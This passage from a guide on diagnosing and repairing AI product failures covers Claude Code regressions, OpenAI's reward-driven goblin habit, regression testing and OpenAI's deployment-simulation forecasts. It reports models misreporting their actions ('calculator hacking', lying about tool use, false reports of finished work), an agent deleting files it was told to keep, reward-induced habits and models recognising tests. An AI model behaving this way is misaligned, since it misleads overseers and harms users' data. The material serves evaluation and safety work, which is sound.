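Each replay needs many runs, because an intermittent failure can stay away for 20 runs by chance.

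When users complained about Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API and the systems that run the model were unaffected, which left the product as the remaining place to look. But the three faulty changes had reached different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Engineers should therefore sort complaints by date, version and model before they look for a single cause.

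Some failures involve parts owned by different teams. The bug that made Claude forget its reasoning came from the way Claude Code, the API and the model's extended thinking interacted. Each team could have tested its own part and found nothing wrong, so one person should stay responsible for a failure like this until someone confirms the cause.

### Stopgaps and lasting repairs

A mostly harmless failure at OpenAI shows why a team may need more than one repair. Its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, and the company and some users noticed these mentions increase further after the release of GPT-5.4, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used to train "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. The reward favoured answers that mentioned such creatures,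 and the habit then spread beyond that personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes repairs at three levels:

- Product: OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell.
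- Prompt: GPT-5.5 never had the personality but mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's developer message to limit this.
- Training: OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words.

A prompt change is quick, but it covers only products that use that prompt. A deployer who calls the same model through the API will still see goblins in its output. Changing the training can remove the habit from every product that uses the model, but only for models the company hasn't finished yet. Prompt changes can also do damage, as Anthropic's word limits did, so each temporary fix needs an owner and a removal date.

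For severe failures, a fix outside the model is often safer. If the product asks the user before it deletes a folder that contains files, the files survive even when the model makes the same mistake again.

### Turning one report into a regression test

The report about a folder that Claude Code should have removed only if it was empty contains one prompt and one bad result. If engineers test only that prompt, the model may handle it correctly but still delete files when someone words the request differently. The test should cover the rule that the agent broke, which is to check a condition before deleting anything.

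| What to vary | Examples |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Delete it if it's empty"; "get rid of it unless there's something inside" |
| Contents | One hidden file; a subfolder; the only copy of a document |
| Condition | Empty; older than a year; already backed up |
| Setup | Windows or Mac; sandbox on or off; a request in Spanish |
| Position | The condition is in the last message, or 50 messages earlier |
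| Cases where deletion is right | The folder is empty; the user wants it gone regardless |

The last row prevents a model from passing by refusing to delete anything. The test program should inspect the disk after each run, because the agent's report of what it did may be false.

The engineers then use the cases as follows:

1. Run them on the old version. If it passes, the test doesn't reproduce the failure.
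2. Hide about a third of the cases from the people making the repair.
3. Run every case several times on the repaired version. If it passes the cases those people saw but fails the hidden ones, they have repaired the examples and not the failure.
4. Keep the test and run it before every release that changes the model, prompt or product.

Suppose 40 cases, run five times each, produce 30 failures on the old version and none on the new one. The repair has clearly helped, but the new version's true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent (3 ÷ 200), or somewhat higher because repeated runs of one case resemble each other.

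Detecting a small decline takes a much larger test. If a prompt change lowers the success rate from 80 to 77 percent, a team needs about 2,900 independent tasks per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The team needs fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. The test must also recreate the conditions of the failure. To reproduce the bug that appeared after an hour's break, engineers could move the program's clock forward.

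### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A regression test catches the return of a known failure, but a repaired model may also fail in ways that nobody has reported. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which the company published in June 2026, looks for those by giving the new model recent conversations that people had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

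1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and discard the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a language model with fixed instructions count each known kind. Its rate in the sample is the forecast for the new model.
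5. After release, count the same behaviours in real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. They included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, API traffic and chats with attached files. The behaviours included disallowed content, such as extremism, and misaligned actions, such as lying about using a tool.

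They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the disallowed-content categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the test found no violations in any of the models and so couldn't predict a change. Including smaller changes narrows the gap, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

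Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these categories, but nobody can tell in advance which they will be.

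The final forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made after its release. Williams and colleagues registered their original forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but those did not beat Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin. On 20 April, before looking at the results, they replaced them with forecasts from an improved simulation, and these did. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, which reduced the simulation's advantage. They say the final result shouldn't be called confirmatory.

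### Calculator hacking, rare failures and tools

The best example of a new failure is "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, the automated search found the behaviour, so OpenAI would have known in time. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common failure, found in hindsight.

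For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Williams and colleagues showed this by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own recent conversations, where a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

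Simulation mostly misses rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for that afterwards, as in stratified sampling. But old conversations may never trigger a failure that depends on a new feature. The simulation also covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react. Early trials with several replies, however, did not improve the forecasts much.

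Sessions that use tools are difficult to replay because an unreleased agent that can delete files should not work on live systems. OpenAI tried replacing the tools with a language model that simulates their output, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. The simulated output was more realistic when the model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network connections. The model could also run commands in the copy, where deletions would not affect live systems.

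A language model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the simulator had none of this help, the model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulator had all of it, the figure was 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 was used both to simulate the sessions and to judge them, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles.

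Realism also matters because models often recognise artificial tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of items in conventional test sets. It seemed to recognise the conventional items from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Engineers should therefore build regression tests from real transcripts where users have agreed to this use.

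### WildChat as a public substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, and were right 64 percent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time.

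Sheahan and Carroll included two more models and found an average error of roughly a factor of three. The old conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate. For six behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that gap, since the average error for all misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6. Even so, WildChat is not a suitable basis for estimating how often a coding agent deletes files.

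Outsiders usually can't see the model's written reasoning either. Hiding it from the model that graded the replies raised the average misalignment error only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because the reasoning shows doubts that the answer leaves out.

### Can a model learn directly from complaints?

Diagnosing failures one at a time is slow, so some researchers have tried training models directly on users' feedback. Liu and colleagues took conversations in which a user had complained and asked GPT-4o-mini to write two better answers, one from the original request alone and one from the request and the complaint. They trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on one kind of answer or the other. Language models graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 mostly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder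 requests.

| Model and benchmark | Trained on answers written without the complaint | Trained on answers written with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

The complaints used for these scores came from WildChat. They helped on the short questions and hurt on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. They also used a reward model, a program that scores answers, to compare the two kinds of answer directly, with complaints from LMSYS. It scored the answer written with the complaint higher 48 percent of the time when the complaint was included in its input, and 19 percent when it wasn't. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal to learn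 from.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the grading instead. They collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations and removed those that reflected only personal taste, such as wanting a vegan pasta recipe. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised each answer with and without the complaint, and an LLM judge checked whether the revision had solved the user's problem.

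| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Problem solved with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the corrected answer in decisive cases | 34% | 54% |

The last row covers cases in which only the revision made with the complaint solved the problem. The judge, now without the complaint, had to pick the better revision or declare a tie. A tie counted as wrong, so 50 percent isn't the score for guessing. Even so, the judge often missed the correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges favoured changes of style, and that a model was worse at recognising a correction when it couldn't solve the problem itself.

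The evidence from real users is weak because people often disagreed with the judge about whether a revision had solved the problem (Cohen's kappa was only 0.24 on 63 examples). The 89 and 53 percent figures depend on that judge, as does the choice of decisive cases. The judge also looked for changes that the complaint asked for, which favors a model that has read the complaint, even if the user was mistaken.

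A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers planted known errors in good answers, for example by changing a database command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes all users. Here agreement with people was 0.81. With feedback, the share of errors corrected rose from 86 to 96 percent for the large model and from 43 to 78 percent for the small one. The judge identified only 55 percent of the large model's decisive corrections.

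The small model corrected more errors when the feedback was more informative. On a subset of these cases, it corrected 49 percent of the errors with no feedback, 60 percent when told only that the answer was wrong, 66 percent when told what was wrong and 81 percent when told how to fix it. So a thumbs-down alone is useful, though less useful than a description of the problem.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers without training a model, and showed that a complaint helps repair the answer it refers to. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on complaints improves answers to other people's questions. Biased grading might explain part of their poor results, but nobody has shown that it explains the large drop on WildBench. Meanwhile, a team can use complaints to write repairs and tests, and to tell the judge which problem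 to check.

### Sorting the logs before training

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, tried to separate useful feedback from noise before training on it. Their method, UNO, dates from February 2026 and works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each user's feedback into rules. If someone complains that a news report about a research paper is too technical, one rule might be to use plain language. The model then rewrites its answer to follow the rules.
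2. A program groups conversations with similar requests and rules.
3. For each group, the model predicts the rules without seeing the feedback. If its predictions are close, UNO trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to answer such requests. If they are far off, or the adapter performs poorly in a check, UNO trains a critic that comments on the model's draft so that the model can revise it.
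4. A new request goes to the most similar group, or to the unchanged model if no group is close enough.

On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users, UNO improved the scores of two models on all four kinds of task, by 0.8 to 6.1 points on a scale adjusted to 100. Four of the eight improvements were statistically significant. Ordinary training on the same data was unreliable. With Qwen3-8B on short requests that need long answers, it lowered the score from 74 to about 70, while UNO raised it to 77. UNO also beat the other methods on real conversations from WildChat, although a reward model graded the answers and the users had been talking to different models. UNO's answers took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

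Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UNO can't distinguish valuable feedback that the model didn't predict from feedback that is simply wrong. This is a serious limit for failure reports, because the most useful ones often describe errors the model fails to detect. Training can also hide a fault outside the model. If a bug in the product deletes the model's earlier reasoning, training an adapter won't restore it. Engineers should identify the cause first and train on feedback only where the model is at fault.

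### Replying to the person who reported it

A reporter should hear from the company more than once.

| Message | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | A reference number, a list of the data received and a date for the next message |
| Status | Whether staff have confirmed the failure, merged the report with others or failed to reproduce it |
| Outcome | The version that contains the repair, or the reason for leaving the failure alone, and any help with the harm |
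| Public notice | Who was affected, between which dates, and what they should do |

Software can send the acknowledgement immediately. The status message should include exactly what staff tried and ask for any missing detail, as in "We ran your request 300 times on version 2.1 and didn't see the failure; which version did you use?" A user who reads only "we found no problem" will think the company doesn't believe them. Before closing the report, staff can ask the user, whose setup produced the failure, to try the repaired version.

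A reply that mentions only the new version isn't enough for someone who lost files, because they also need to know whether they can get them back. If the report came through a deployer, the developer has to tell the deployer the outcome, and the deployer can then inform the user. A company that separates ratings from users' identities can't reply to users individually, but it can publish a notice in the product.

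Anthropic's notice of April 2026 is a useful example to follow. It gave the dates, the affected models and the cause of each fault, and credited users who had sent reports. Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits, and it opened an account on X and promised central threads on GitHub to explain later product decisions. But the notice came three days after the last fix and about seven weeks after the first faulty change. When users can protect themselves, such as by turning on a sandbox, a company should warn them before it has a fix, unless the warning would help attackers.

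### Measuring the whole process

A few figures show whether reports lead to repairs, though each can mislead.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Time from first report to diagnosis | Leaves out failures that nobody has diagnosed |
| Time from the faulty change to its repair | Depends on finding the date of the change |
| Share of failures that users found first | Falls if users stop reporting |
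| Share of reporters who learn the outcome | Rises if staff close reports hastily |
| Share of repaired failures that return | Looks good if nobody runs the old tests |
| Prevalence before and after the repair | Changes if people use the product differently |

If a team diagnoses six failures in two days each and four others remain open after 60 days, the median time to diagnosis for the six is two days, which looks excellent but leaves out the open cases. The team should report those four cases and their age next to the median.

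The starting date matters just as much. The fix for the Codex library bug came one day after Fitch's report, but 100 days after the bug's release. The three Claude Code changes of 2026 were reversed or repaired 34, 15 and 4 days after release. Anthropic hasn't published the date of the first complaint about each, so outsiders can't calculate how long the diagnosis took. A company should count from the earliest report in the failure cluster, even if staff recognised what it meant only weeks later.

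To calculate the share of failures that users found first, staff compare the date of the first user report of each failure with the date of the first internal alert. They should calculate this share separately for each severity level, because a company whose tests catch 90 percent of all failures before users do may still learn about most of its L1 and L2 failures from the people harmed.
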